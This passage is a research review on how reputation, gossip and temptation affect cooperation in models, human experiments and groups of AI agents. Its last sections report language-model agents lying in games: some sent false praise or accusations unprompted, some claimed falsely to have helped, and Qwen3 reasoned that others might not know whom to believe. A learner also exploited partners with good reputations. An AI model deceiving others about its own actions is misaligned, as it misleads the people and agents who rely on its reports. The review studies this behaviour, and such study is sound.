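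Lowering γ replaces first-hand experience with the opinions of others, so the comparison shows that second-hand opinion is a poor substitute for experience. It doesn't show that hearing bad reports in addition to one's own experience would do harm. Even with γ = 0, cooperation was generally higher than in the older model without reputation, which suggests that reputation limited defection. The comparison with the older model is rough, since its players copied whoever earned most.

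Ma and colleagues studied a case where filled triangles do carry information. Before acting towards a neighbour, players could see how that neighbour was treated by most of the people who shared a filled triangle with them both. Some players followed a norm called "kick Jimmy when he is down" and defected on anyone whom the majority defected on. Others followed "send in the cavalry" and cooperated with the victim. Under two other norms, players either rewarded or resented people whom the majority treated well.

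With all four norms competing, cooperation was higher than in the benchmark at every combination of payoffs and filled triangles, but it still fell as the researchers filled more triangles with a prisoner's dilemma. So third-party information did not cause the decline here, and on balance limited it.

However, with every triangle filled and g = 1 in the aligned game, players cooperated more when they could see about a fifth of their neighbours than when they could see all of them. The two hostile norms were also more common when players could see all their neighbours. This is the closest these models come to showing that seeing bad treatment leads to more of it, but the restricted view also limited whom players could copy.

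### The missing controls

One way to separate the effect of reputation from that of payoffs would be to give all three games the same payoffs and vary the share of filled triangles. Under the published equations, filling triangles should then have no effect. If cooperation still fell, the cause would have to be extra weight that filled triangles carry in the reputation steps.

Researchers could also change the opinions while keeping the payoffs and triangles the same. Freezing opinions at their starting values would stop them from responding to behaviour. Shuffling each player's opinions among its neighbours every round would keep the number of bad opinions the same but disconnect them from behaviour. If filling triangles reduced cooperation just as quickly after shuffling, the spread of bad reputations would merely reflect the collapse, not contribute to it.

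Researchers could isolate the effect of bad reputations by letting opinions fade after a defection without subtracting the extra step. They would also need more than five networks. If each run were equally likely to end in full cooperation or full defection, average cooperation across five runs would have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

### Overlap without harsher payoffs

Filling triangles does not change how much groups overlap. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) varied the overlap directly, in a model without reputation. Each of the 1,500 players took part in four two-person games and two three-person games. The main payoffs in the three-person game were double those in the two-person game, so meeting two people together was worth about as much as meeting them separately. In both games, g was 0.1.

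The researchers then rewired the pairs to change how many also met in a group of three. More overlap increased cooperation if players often carried over what they copied from one size of group to the other, but made no difference if they rarely did.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for public goods games in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*. In three of their five models of imitation, players favoured successful groups when deciding whom to copy, and more overlap between groups lowered the return on contributions needed for cooperation to spread. Overlap did not affect this threshold in the other two models. The results assume that payoffs only weakly influence imitation.

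Overlapping groups do not seem to weaken cooperation by themselves, but neither study includes reputation, so overlap might still do harm by spreading bad reputations. A sudden collapse would not be evidence that reputation was responsible. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023), three-person games produced bistability without reputations, and a larger share of such games reduced the number of cooperators needed at the start. Pérez-Reche adds that abrupt changes and bistability are common in pairwise systems too, so they are not evidence of a particular kind of interaction.

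### Judging one act against several people

In the model of Du and colleagues, groups affect payoffs, but players still judge how each neighbour treats one person at a time. In the model in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, judgements also depend on the group. In it, three people drawn at random from a very large population play a public goods game.

A member with one good partner and one bad partner cannot help the good one without also helping the bad one. Observers therefore judge each decision by the member's own reputation and by how many of the other two are good. Under all 128 successful rules mentioned earlier, a good member who refuses to contribute because one partner is bad keeps a good reputation unless observers make a mistake.

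Refusing as soon as one partner is bad makes cooperation very resistant to temptation. With three players, the earlier formula for g becomes (1 − M/3)/(M − 1), where M is the multiplier. With error rates of 2%, the researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and behaviour:

| Multiplier | g | Stable cooperative combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 128 |
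| 1.02 | 33 | 24 |

The 128 that survive at g = 6.3 are the same successful rules, each paired with the one behaviour that suits it. They also achieve about 90% of the highest possible payoff. But 12 of them can trap a population in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation, because members with bad reputations struggle to recover when few others have good ones.

Under one of the strictest of these rules, a bad member can recover only by contributing when both partners are good. This example assumes that members always act as they intend, and that observers wrongly condemn 5% of the acts they should approve but almost never approve acts they should condemn. If h is the share of members with good reputations, good members lose theirs at a rate of 0.05h and bad members recover at a rate of 0.95h²(1 − h). Recovery is faster when h is between about 6% and 94%. The share of good members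 therefore settles near 94% if it starts above about 6%. If it starts lower, it falls to almost zero and contributions stop.

Bad reputation does cause failure here. The two populations have the same payoffs and rules, and differ only in how many people start with bad reputations. However, temptation does not appear in the equation, so raising it would not speed up the decline unless people also changed their behaviour. The trap also requires wrongful condemnations to be far more common than wrongful approvals. In the case the researchers examined most closely, it disappeared when the ratio was about 20 to 1 or lower.

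The groups in this model form at random for each game, so the trap does not depend on lasting, overlapping groups. On a network, a few people with bad reputations might create the trap locally. Someone whose regular partners were mostly bad would rarely play with two good partners at once, even if most of the population had good reputations.

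## What happens in groups of people

The models described so far make assumptions about how group members judge each other, whom they copy and how they respond to payoffs. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying people to play the same games. Most experiments change either the payoffs or what players know about each other, so they test parts of the process separately.

### How much temptation matters

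In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured temptation as (T − R)/T and risk as (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by being the only one to cooperate. Temptation best explained differences in cooperation between games with a fixed number of rounds, while risk best explained them between games that people played only once.

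In an article for the LSE, Mengel gives the example of the game show *Golden Balls*, where two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. Here g = 1, but a finalist facing a stealer loses nothing by splitting, because stealing would also earn nothing. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often.

The result for one-shot games may depend on which games are included. Gächter and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 36 of 73 games that met both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The estimated effect of risk shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Temptation had no significant effect either, although 36 games is a small sample.

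Their own experiments varied the payoffs and left reputation out. Players were anonymous and learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end. In the first experiment, 162 students and 160 online workers each played eight different games. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table groups the games by g and shows the average share of players who cooperated.

| g | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
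|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 47% | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | 36% | 46% | 52% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% | 55% |

Cooperation fell as g rose from 0.33 to 1, but it did not collapse suddenly, and more than a quarter of players still cooperated at g = 3. Among those who played a single game, cooperation also depended on why g was high. At g = 1, about 56% cooperated when T was high, compared with 49% when mutual cooperation gained them little.

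Players also seem to have underestimated how much temptation changed other people's behaviour. When T rose from 600 to 800, students cooperated about 9 percentage points less, but their estimate of the chance that their partner would cooperate fell by only about 3 points. If people make the same mistake in a group with reputations, then when temptation rises, they could keep trusting members who have begun to defect.

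### How defection spreads between neighbours

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses an online experiment to study what happens when people can see and respond to each other's choices. Groups of about 20 people played on a network. In each round, players chose whether to pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, so g = 1. They had to treat all their neighbours alike. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

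The experiment varied how easily players could change neighbours, from fixed networks, where they could not, to "viscous" and "fluid" ones. After each round in the viscous and fluid networks, the program picked 10% and 30% of all pairs respectively, showed one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that member make or break the link. The temptation to defect stayed the same throughout, and players in every network saw how their neighbours had acted.

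The next table converts the study's estimates into odds. It shows what happened when the share of neighbours who defected, or who cooperated, was 50 percentage points higher.

| Network | Odds that a cooperator switched to defection, with more defecting neighbours | Odds that a defector switched to cooperation, with more cooperating neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.2 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
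| Viscous | 6.1 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Fluid | 3.6 times as high | 2.1 times as high |

Defection spread in all three networks from the start. In fluid networks, neighbours' cooperation had a clear effect only from about the fifth round. Before then, players often switched to cooperation even when most of their neighbours were defecting, probably because they hoped to attract more cooperative ones.

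Cooperation declined in the fixed and viscous networks but held steady in the fluid ones, where cooperators found it easier to gain and keep cooperative neighbours. A player in a fixed network could not stop helping one defector without also withdrawing help from innocent neighbours, whereas cutting a link hurt only the person on the other end.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that people often defect to retaliate, even when they would do better to keep cooperating and attract new partners. Whatever the motive, defection spread here without any gossip, as it does in Kandori's model, so cooperation can decline even when nobody passes on bad reports.

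The evidence that cooperation spreads is weaker. Three earlier experiments on fixed networks found that only defection spread, and *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* also found no spread of cooperation. Jordan and colleagues point out that players in those three experiments saw their neighbours' earnings, which may have discouraged defectors from switching to cooperation because defectors usually earned more.

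### Gossip in the laboratory

Gossip can look helpful when the comparison group knows nothing about anyone, so a fairer test compares it with direct observation, as Sommerfeld and colleagues did in 2007 and 2008. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports that people in the first experiment cooperated less when they relied on gossip than when they saw others' behaviour for themselves, while people in the second cooperated more. The gossip in the first experiment consisted of single statements based on part of a person's record, whereas in the second it reflected the complete record. Neither experiment tested the effect of temptation.

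The claim in that paper's title comes from a simulation whose agents began with about a 50% chance of cooperating. When the program paired them at random and they responded in kind to what they knew of a partner, truthful gossip did no better than first-hand experience, and gossip containing only bad news reduced cooperation. The human experiments that the paper reviews are less bleak. In trust games run by Fonseca and Peters, cooperation fell when the experimenters distorted messages but rose when participants chose to lie, mostly by exaggerating to punish defectors or help the listener. People lied twice as often when they were competing.

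Gossip may also work better when people can act on it by excluding someone. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz tested this combination in *Gossip and ostracism promote cooperation in groups* (2014) and found that it increased cooperation. Like cutting a link, exclusion affects only the defector.

Two experiments at Corvinus University of Budapest examined gossip among people who could not choose their partners. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, studied 160 participants, and Samu and Takács studied 234 students. Participants in both experiments played prisoner's dilemmas with randomly assigned partners. From the sixth round, they could gossip by sending each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and could keep private scores from 0 to 100.

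The payoffs R, P and S were the same in both experiments, but T was 2,000 forints in one and 2,500 in the other. Comparing the experiments therefore gives a rough idea of how temptation and gossip interact.

| | g = 0.5 (Samu and Takács) | g = 1 (Samu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First five rounds, without gossip | 39% cooperated | 24% cooperated |
| Sixth round, when gossip became possible | 52% | 30% |
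| Later rounds | fell to 30% by the last round | fell back to the starting level or below |

Cooperation was lower in the experiment with the higher temptation to defect, and it rose less there when gossip became possible. The two experiments took place more than two years apart and differed in other ways, so temptation may not explain the whole gap.

In both experiments, people played the sixth round before anyone had sent a message, so information about other players cannot explain the jump in cooperation. People may have cooperated more because they knew others would soon be able to talk about them, or because they treated the new phase as a fresh start.

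Each experiment also varied the conditions under which people gossiped. Samu and colleagues gave some participants a limited number of reputation points to hand out, and paid some according to their own scores. Only the combination of limited points and payment significantly raised cooperation, from 21% to 33%, but the effect did not last.

Samu and Takács found that cooperation averaged 44% when participants competed for large reputation payments and 32% when the payments were small. It averaged 31% when participants could ask for a second opinion, 40% when they could return gossip to its sender, and 42% when they could do neither. Second opinions often contradicted the first, and people who could ask for them became more reluctant to praise players with good reputations.

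Reputations were nevertheless fairly informative. When a partner defected, participants lowered that person's score by about 9 points, while a negative message lowered it by about 5 compared with a neutral one. Players who had cooperated more also received more cooperation. Overall cooperation still declined, so a working reputation system was not enough to sustain it.

Gossip was also more positive than the players' behaviour warranted, so too much praise may have been a bigger problem than slander. Most choices in the experiment were defections, but 46% of messages were positive and only 23% were negative.

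Neither experiment had comparison groups that continued without gossip. Cooperation usually declines in repeated experiments of this kind, so gossip might have slowed the decline, sped it up or made no difference.

### True and false reports

In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021), 160 students in Valencia played in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.5, so g was 1.25 for one defector among contributors. Between blocks of ten rounds, they sent messages saying that someone "cooperates" or "does not cooperate". The experiment added a reason to build a good reputation, because at the end two randomly chosen leaders picked members for a final, more profitable game.

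In one version of the experiment, only the team that contributed more was paid for the final game, and people in that version contributed more from the start. Cooperators also sent more honest messages than defectors. All participants could gossip, so the experiment tested competition between teams and cannot show the effect of gossip itself. The temptation to defect did not vary in the main game.

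Participants began each message about another person with "I know that" or "Someone told me that". Of the "I know that" messages, 62% were true, 22% were false, and the rest were about people the sender had never played with. Of the "Someone told me that" messages, 56% matched the last message the sender had received about the person and 39% contradicted it.

These error rates are much higher than those in most of the gossip models. If errors are equally likely in both directions and independent of each other, a first-hand report repeated by one listener would be correct only about 54% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem. Giardini and colleagues judged whether a report was true by comparing the target's contributions with the group average, so some "false" reports may reflect an honest difference of opinion. Participants also had nothing to lose by sending careless messages.

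Reports in daily life usually pass through fewer people. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, texted 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days and asked whether they had recently shared or heard information about an absent person. About three-quarters of the 5,284 reports came from first-hand experience. About 36% of the gossip was negative, 33% positive and the rest neutral. Only 15% was about someone breaking a social norm.

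Listeners believed most of what they heard, and rated 63% of it as definitely true. They were slightly more sceptical when the speaker and the target had conflicting interests, but hearing the same thing from several sources made no measurable difference.

People shared negative gossip mainly with someone they valued, about someone they both valued less. A bad reputation may therefore spread within a group of friends without reaching everyone else. When gossip made a person seem trustworthy, listeners said they were more willing to help them and less inclined to avoid them. The study measured intentions, not actual help, and participants may have kept their nastiest gossip to themselves.

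### When people excuse a refusal

Whether a bad reputation spreads from defectors to people who refuse to help them depends on how others judge the refusal. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, studied these judgments using 1,850 responses from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant read one of 18 stories about restaurant workers. In one, Alice, who always covers for her colleagues, refuses to take a night shift for Bob, who rarely covers for anyone. The stories differed in whether Alice helped Bob and in whether she and Bob each had a good, bad or unknown reputation.

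Participants' judgements fitted a pattern with three levels of reputation: good, neutral and bad. Helping anyone raised a person's reputation by one level, and refusing to help lowered it by one level, unless the person refused had a bad reputation. In that case, the refuser's reputation stayed the same. Alice would keep her good name after refusing Bob, and a worker with a neutral name who refused him would stay neutral. Participants excused the refusal without rewarding it, much as they would under the standing rule (L1).

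Gradual judgement would change the earlier example in which one defection led to five bad reputations. When A refused E, A would fall only from good to neutral. If B then refused A, B would also become neutral, because observers would not excuse refusing someone who did not yet have a bad reputation. The chain would end if members helped people with neutral reputations, but it could continue if they helped only those with good ones.

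Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population that used this assessment rule at g = 0.5. Depending on the rates of mistakes and random changes in strategy, either nearly everyone cooperated or the cooperation rate settled at about one-third. When nearly everyone cooperated, most members helped people with good or neutral reputations. At the lower rate, the most common strategy was to help only people with neutral reputations.

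Samu and colleagues found that participants in Budapest were less forgiving. Refusing a partner with a bad score damaged a player's reputation almost as much as refusing one with a good score. The stories in the Japanese study made both people's reputations clear, whereas the Budapest players had to form their own opinions of 19 strangers identified only by numbers. People may be willing to excuse a justified refusal but not do so when they cannot tell, or do not stop to consider, whether it was justified. The Japanese participants also had no money at stake, and neither study tested whether people become less forgiving when temptation rises.

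### Sellers on eBay

Buyers on eBay rate sellers publicly, so future customers can see a seller's bad reputation. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers' histories and found that sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week after the first negative rating. If those rates held for ten weeks, a seller starting at 100 sales a week would reach about 163 without the negative rating but fall to about 43 with it.

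Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, although each had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The researchers observed a real market and did not vary temptation or reputation. There are at least three possible reasons why the later ratings came faster.

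Sellers may have behaved worse after losing a perfect record, in which case a bad reputation would help cause further defection. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, proposed a model in which the first negative rating damages a seller's reputation, so the seller makes less effort. Sales then fall and complaints become more frequent.

Alternatively, buyers may have complained more readily about the same service. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, model eBay buyers as more likely to share an experience when it teaches them something about the seller. Suppose good sellers disappoint 1% of buyers and bad sellers disappoint 10%. A buyer who is 99% sure that a seller is good becomes 91% sure after one disappointing purchase. A buyer who starts out 91% sure becomes 50% sure. The second buyer has learned much more and so has more reason to leave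 a rating.

But if buyers reasoned this way, the second negative rating should also hurt sales more than the first, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found the opposite. Complaints might still become more common, perhaps because buyers feel less awkward leaving a negative rating after somebody else has.

The third possibility is that some sellers had already decided to leave and stopped trying to please customers, which would explain the cluster of bad ratings before they left. Such behavior resembles the last-meeting defections in Albert and Rusch's model.

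Some sellers probably got bad ratings because they were preparing to leave eBay, but this does not necessarily explain the faster complaints about sellers who stayed. Sellers may have behaved worse after their first negative rating, which fits the overall pattern well, but the ratings alone cannot rule out that buyers just complained more readily. Researchers could test this by making purchases before and after a seller's first negative rating, then checking whether any change in conduct also appeared among sellers who stayed on eBay for a long time.

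### Which links have appeared in people

The studies support many of the individual links between temptation, a bad name and collapse, but not the whole chain.

| Link | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Higher temptation leads to more defection | Observed, most clearly when people play a fixed number of rounds or several games with different payoffs |
| Defecting damages a person's reputation | Observed in both Budapest experiments |
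| Listeners believe bad reports and lower their opinion of the target | Observed in the laboratory and consistent with reports from daily life |
| People with bad names receive less help or business | Observed in the laboratory and on eBay |
| Refusing someone with a bad name damages the refuser's reputation | Observed in one Budapest experiment, but not in the Japanese stories |
| People surrounded by defectors start to defect | Observed in fixed and changing networks, without gossip |
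| A bad name makes its owner behave worse | Possible on eBay, but other explanations remain |
| Spreading bad reports makes cooperation collapse sooner or more often | Not tested by these studies |

None of these studies varied both temptation and reputation in the same experiment. To test the last link, researchers could raise T partway through a game in groups that had been cooperating, and let only half of the groups gossip. They would need many groups because of bistability, whereas the Budapest experiments had only two sessions per combination of conditions.

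## What happens in groups of AI agents

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents many times and change one thing at a time, which they can rarely do with people. Several studies of AI agents therefore include a control group that plays the same game without reputation, which the Budapest experiments lacked. Researchers have done much less to vary the temptation to defect.

Some of these agents are reinforcement learners, which start with no information about the game and adjust their behaviour based on rewards. Others are language models, which receive the rules and other agents' messages as text before choosing an action.

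### Why reputation is hard to discover

As in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, a good reputation brings no benefit until others act on it. An agent in a group that ignores reputations therefore learns to defect. If the others learn the same way, none of them ever has a reason to start basing cooperation on reputation.

Even in a group of discriminators, a learner has trouble tracing a reward back to the help that earned it. A witness rates the act, a third agent sees the rating, and that agent's help may arrive many rounds later, mixed with the effects of everything else the learner did. *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls this the influence attribution problem and describes earlier attempts to get around it. In 2021, for example, Anastassacos and colleagues gave public reputation labels to Q-learners, which keep running estimates of what each action earns. Zhao and colleagues' lattice agents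 learn the same way. Cooperation emerged only after Anastassacos and colleagues added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners a bonus.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, had more success with Q-learners. They simulated 100 agents who met at random and played a donation game with a benefit five times the cost (g = 0.25). The program labelled agents good or bad by image scoring. Agents saw a partner's label 90% of the time and otherwise assumed it was good. Their initial estimates favoured defection, but they chose at random at first and experimented less as the run went on. Across 100 runs, the agents moved from defecting to helping partners with good labels.

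The condition for this behaviour to be stable resembles the earlier one for recognising a defector. A refusal saves c now but forfeits b in the next meeting if the partner sees the bad label, which happens with probability q. If γ is the weight that an agent gives to the next meeting, helping pays when

γq > c/b, or γq > g/(1 + g).

With the simulation's values of γ = 0.999 and q = 0.9, cooperation should be stable up to a g of about 8.9. If agents gave the next meeting half as much weight as the present one, the limit would fall to about 0.8. Geng and colleagues simulated only g = 0.25, so they did not test these limits.

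The researchers also required agents to refuse anyone they saw as bad, so agents only had to learn whether to help those they saw as good. This meant that bad labels mattered from the start. While everybody was still choosing at random, an agent with a good label received help about 50% of the time and one with a bad label about 5%. That difference was worth 2.25 to an agent, more than the 1 it gave up by helping. At any g above about 0.8, the difference would have been too small, and early experience would have favoured defection.

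Not letting agents choose how to respond to bad partners also hides the scoring dilemma, because agents who could choose would gain by helping defectors too. The leading eight rules avoid this problem. Geng and colleagues found that all eight can be stable if agents always see each other's labels and γ exceeds c/b, and that learners starting from universal defection could reach each of them.

Their analysis also shows why a control without reputation matters. Two identical learners can seem to cooperate even without reputation if they start with high expectations and rarely experiment. Because they switch to defection at the same moment, each gets a low payoff from defecting and switches back. This can happen when the share of random choices is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 55% at g = 0.25 and 11% at g = 4. This effect is unlikely to explain the cooperation in the reputation runs, because those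 agents started out favouring defection.

### Tracing an act through the group

*The Reciprocity Gradient* tackles the attribution problem directly. In its version of the donation game, donors can give any amount from 0 to 1, and recipients then publicly rate them from 0 to 1. A single learner joins a group whose other members follow fixed rules, and repeats four steps:

1. It plays a batch of games and records everyone's public actions and ratings.
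2. It fits a model of how each of the others gives help and rates people.
3. It replays the same meetings in simulation, with these models standing in for the other members.
4. It calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would alter all later ratings and rewards, and then adjusts its behaviour in the direction that earns more.

The last step multiplies the effects along each path from an act to a later reward, then adds up the paths. Suppose that giving 0.10 more raises the learner's rating by 0.08, and that the next donor responds by giving 0.04 more. The learner loses 0.10c and gains 0.04b, so giving more benefits the learner overall if b/c is above 2.5, which is the same as the temptation g being below about 0.67. If several later donors see the rating, giving more also benefits the learner at higher values of g.

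In the hardest test, the learner had to decide both how much to give and how to rate others. Some of its partners always defected, while others gave more when both they and the learner had good reputations. The learner earned about 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Standard learning methods ended up treating everyone alike, and the two methods whose behaviour the paper plots gave almost nothing.

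When no pair met more than once, and agents had to rely entirely on reputation, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level. The learner still chose whom to help, but it gave everyone the same rating, so its ratings no longer provided useful information about others.

Accurate models of other agents can also help a learner exploit them. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, the learner sometimes defected on partners with good reputations to collect the temptation payoff, much like the opportunists in Albert and Rusch's simulations.

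The main experiments varied the opponents, the group size and whether pairs met again, but did not vary the temptation to defect or remove reputation. They show how one learner can fit into an existing reputation system, but not how a group of learners could create one.

### When reputation is part of the reward

In *Gossip Agents*, all the agents learn at once. Each round, the program randomly divides 15 agents into three tables of five, and each agent chooses one action to play against everyone at its table. Temptation stays at g = 1. An agent thinks better of anyone it sees cooperate, but it thinks worse of a defector only if it cooperated itself, so it condemns exploitation but ignores mutual defection. Agents then average their opinions with those of the agents within range.

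Agents without reputation learned to defect, while those with it cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far opinions spread made little difference. The paper suggests this is because agents saw four others act in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the group.

The reward design could also explain the cooperation. The researchers added each agent's reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1, to its reward. Among cooperators, a steady cooperator therefore approaches a reward of 2 + 1 = 3 per round, while a persistent defector approaches 3 − 1 = 2. Defection brings a lower reward in the long run even if nobody treats the defector differently. The control group had neither the information nor the bonus, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the cooperation.

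Gossip mattered more in a second game, Harvest, where ten agents moved around collecting apples and could temporarily knock each other out of play. Apples grew back more slowly where few were left, and not at all where there were none. Agents talked to whoever was nearby, so who talked to whom changed as they moved. The average harvest rose above 110 apples with reputation, but without it peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50 as agents learned to strip the fields.

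Agents harvested most sustainably when they shared opinions with the whole group, but this also made their harvests less equal. The paper suggests that everyone could then identify an agent with a bad reputation and knock it out repeatedly, leaving it little chance to recover. As with the crop thefts on Yasawa, attacking someone with a bad reputation did not harm the attacker's reputation. An agent that saw no apples nearby also lowered its opinion of every agent in view, including any that had left apples to regrow.

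### Language models with and without gossip

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a donation game over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those using Gemini 1.5.

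Selection may not have caused these changes, because a model might write more generous strategies in each generation regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore adds a comparison group in which success does not affect survival. Vallinder and Hughes also did not test gossip, because their agents had no way to communicate.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using eight newer models. In each run, nine copies of one model played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, so g was 0.25. The researchers told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and did not ask them to cooperate. Every pair met once, so each agent decided only four times whether to help. In the gossip condition, the recipient then published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, which everyone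 could read for the rest of the game.

The table shows how often agents helped. In the first two conditions, the researchers told them that the game had no fixed end.

| Model | No gossip | Recipients gossip | Recipients gossip, known last round | Donors also report on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
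| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, and payoffs were the same with and without it. This is good evidence that reputation can limit defection among language models, at least when the temptation to defect is low. Differences between models are less certain because each condition had only five runs. Qwen3's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

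When agents knew which round was the last, six of the eight models almost never cooperated, even with gossip. This fits the theory that cooperation unravels backward from a known end. GPT-4o mini kept helping, even though it could have earned more by defecting.

Zhu and colleagues changed how much agents were told to value future payoffs, but did not vary temptation. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation here only if the weight on the next round, γ, is at least c/b, or 0.2. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced cooperation from 100% to 0% for DeepSeek in reasoning mode and from 98% to 1% for o4-mini, but GPT-4o mini cooperated every time at γ = 0.1.

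The same theory predicts that cooperation can survive up to g = 99 when γ is 0.99, but nobody has tested whether these models would cooperate when g is anywhere near that high. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

Gossip could have increased cooperation because agents refused partners with bad reputations, or because expecting others to judge them led them to help. That expectation alone can be enough, since people in Budapest cooperated more before anyone had sent a message. *SODE* (2026) proposes two single-round tests to separate these effects. One pairs a model with strangers who have high, medium or low reputation scores, and the other varies whether anyone can observe the model's choice.

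The first test would also give a rough estimate of how much temptation to defect a model's judgement can offset. Suppose a model helps strangers with high scores 90% of the time and those with low scores 30%. If scores reflect conduct perfectly, the condition h/f > 1 + g implies that cooperation stops being the better choice at g = 2.

### Defectors who stay silent and donors who lie

Zhu and colleagues added a "greedy" agent that always defected and never sent messages. As negative reports about it accumulated, the other agents helped it less often. Reasoning models criticised it more strongly in their reports than chat models did.

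This was a fairly easy test, because only recipients could report on donors and the greedy agent stayed silent, so nobody would hear about a refusal to help it. A defector that reported every refusal might have given discriminators bad reputations and started the chain of refusals seen under image scoring.

The paper's formal argument has the same weakness. It assumes that donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for defecting, and that recipients truthfully report every refusal. A donor who refuses a known defector would then be reported too and lose all future help. The donor would do better to help the defector, so the threat to refuse isn't credible. Agents could fix this by ignoring complaints from known defectors, much as the leading eight rules excuse justified refusals.

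In a second test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars. Zhu and colleagues credit this to agents checking reports against their own experience. Since no pair met twice, agents had no direct experience of their next partner, but they could recognize when someone had lied about them. The difference in earnings also doesn't show how much the lies reduced cooperation.

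Some agents sent false reports without being told to lie. Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help. Qwen3 condemned a donor who had helped and told others to refuse that donor. False first-hand reports were also common in the Valencia experiment. In a simultaneous version of the game, agents were often reluctant to criticise, like the participants in Budapest, and used a negative tone for only about 40% of the defections they saw.

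Cooperation fell more when donors could report on themselves (last column of the table), from 94% to 15% with Llama, from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2 and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. Only 15% of Llama's reports about itself were true, which matches its cooperation rate, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. In one explanation, Qwen3 wrote that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that others might not know whom to believe. Lying did not benefit agents using these three models, which earned much less than when only recipients could report.

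Payoffs did not change when donors gained the ability to report on themselves, so giving donors a way to lie probably caused the collapse in these models, though five runs per model leave some doubt. Donors lied mostly to protect a good reputation after defecting. Models of gossip that include only slander would leave out these lies.

### Cutting links to defectors

The agents in these games could not choose their partners, but the language-model agents in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) could. In the paper's system, RepuNet, each agent tracks its own reputation and those of others. Agents update these reputations after dealing with someone or hearing gossip, then use them to decide whom to stay connected to.

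Ren and colleagues report that RepuNet promoted and sustained cooperation in two scenarios. Bad reputations also reshaped the network, as cooperators formed clusters and exploitative agents became isolated. People in Jordan and colleagues' fluid networks could also drop defectors. RepuNet's agents preferred sharing good news about others to sharing bad news. That might slow a defector's isolation, but it would also make it harder for false accusations to spread.

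A later version of the paper, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), explains that an agent's reputation is always the most recently stored value. A new assessment can therefore replace a bad one, unlike in systems where a single offence damages a reputation for life. An isolated agent may still find it hard to recover, because it has few chances to show that its behaviour has changed.

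Zhu and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues included altruistic agents from the start. The results therefore don't show that purely self-interested agents would build such a network. Two scenarios are also too few to show whether the clusters would survive as temptation rises.

### Distrust and new identities

Reputation can make agents behave better without restoring trust. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers, six buyers and public reviews. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers chose between a cheap standard product and an expensive customised one. A seller earned 2 from a high-quality customised product and 3 from a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality standard product earned 1. If that counts as mutual defection, g was 1 for the seller.

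| Model | High-quality products, without and with reviews | Customised purchases, without and with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 11% → 99% | 8% → 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 26% → 99% | 15% → 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 13% | 3% → 0% |

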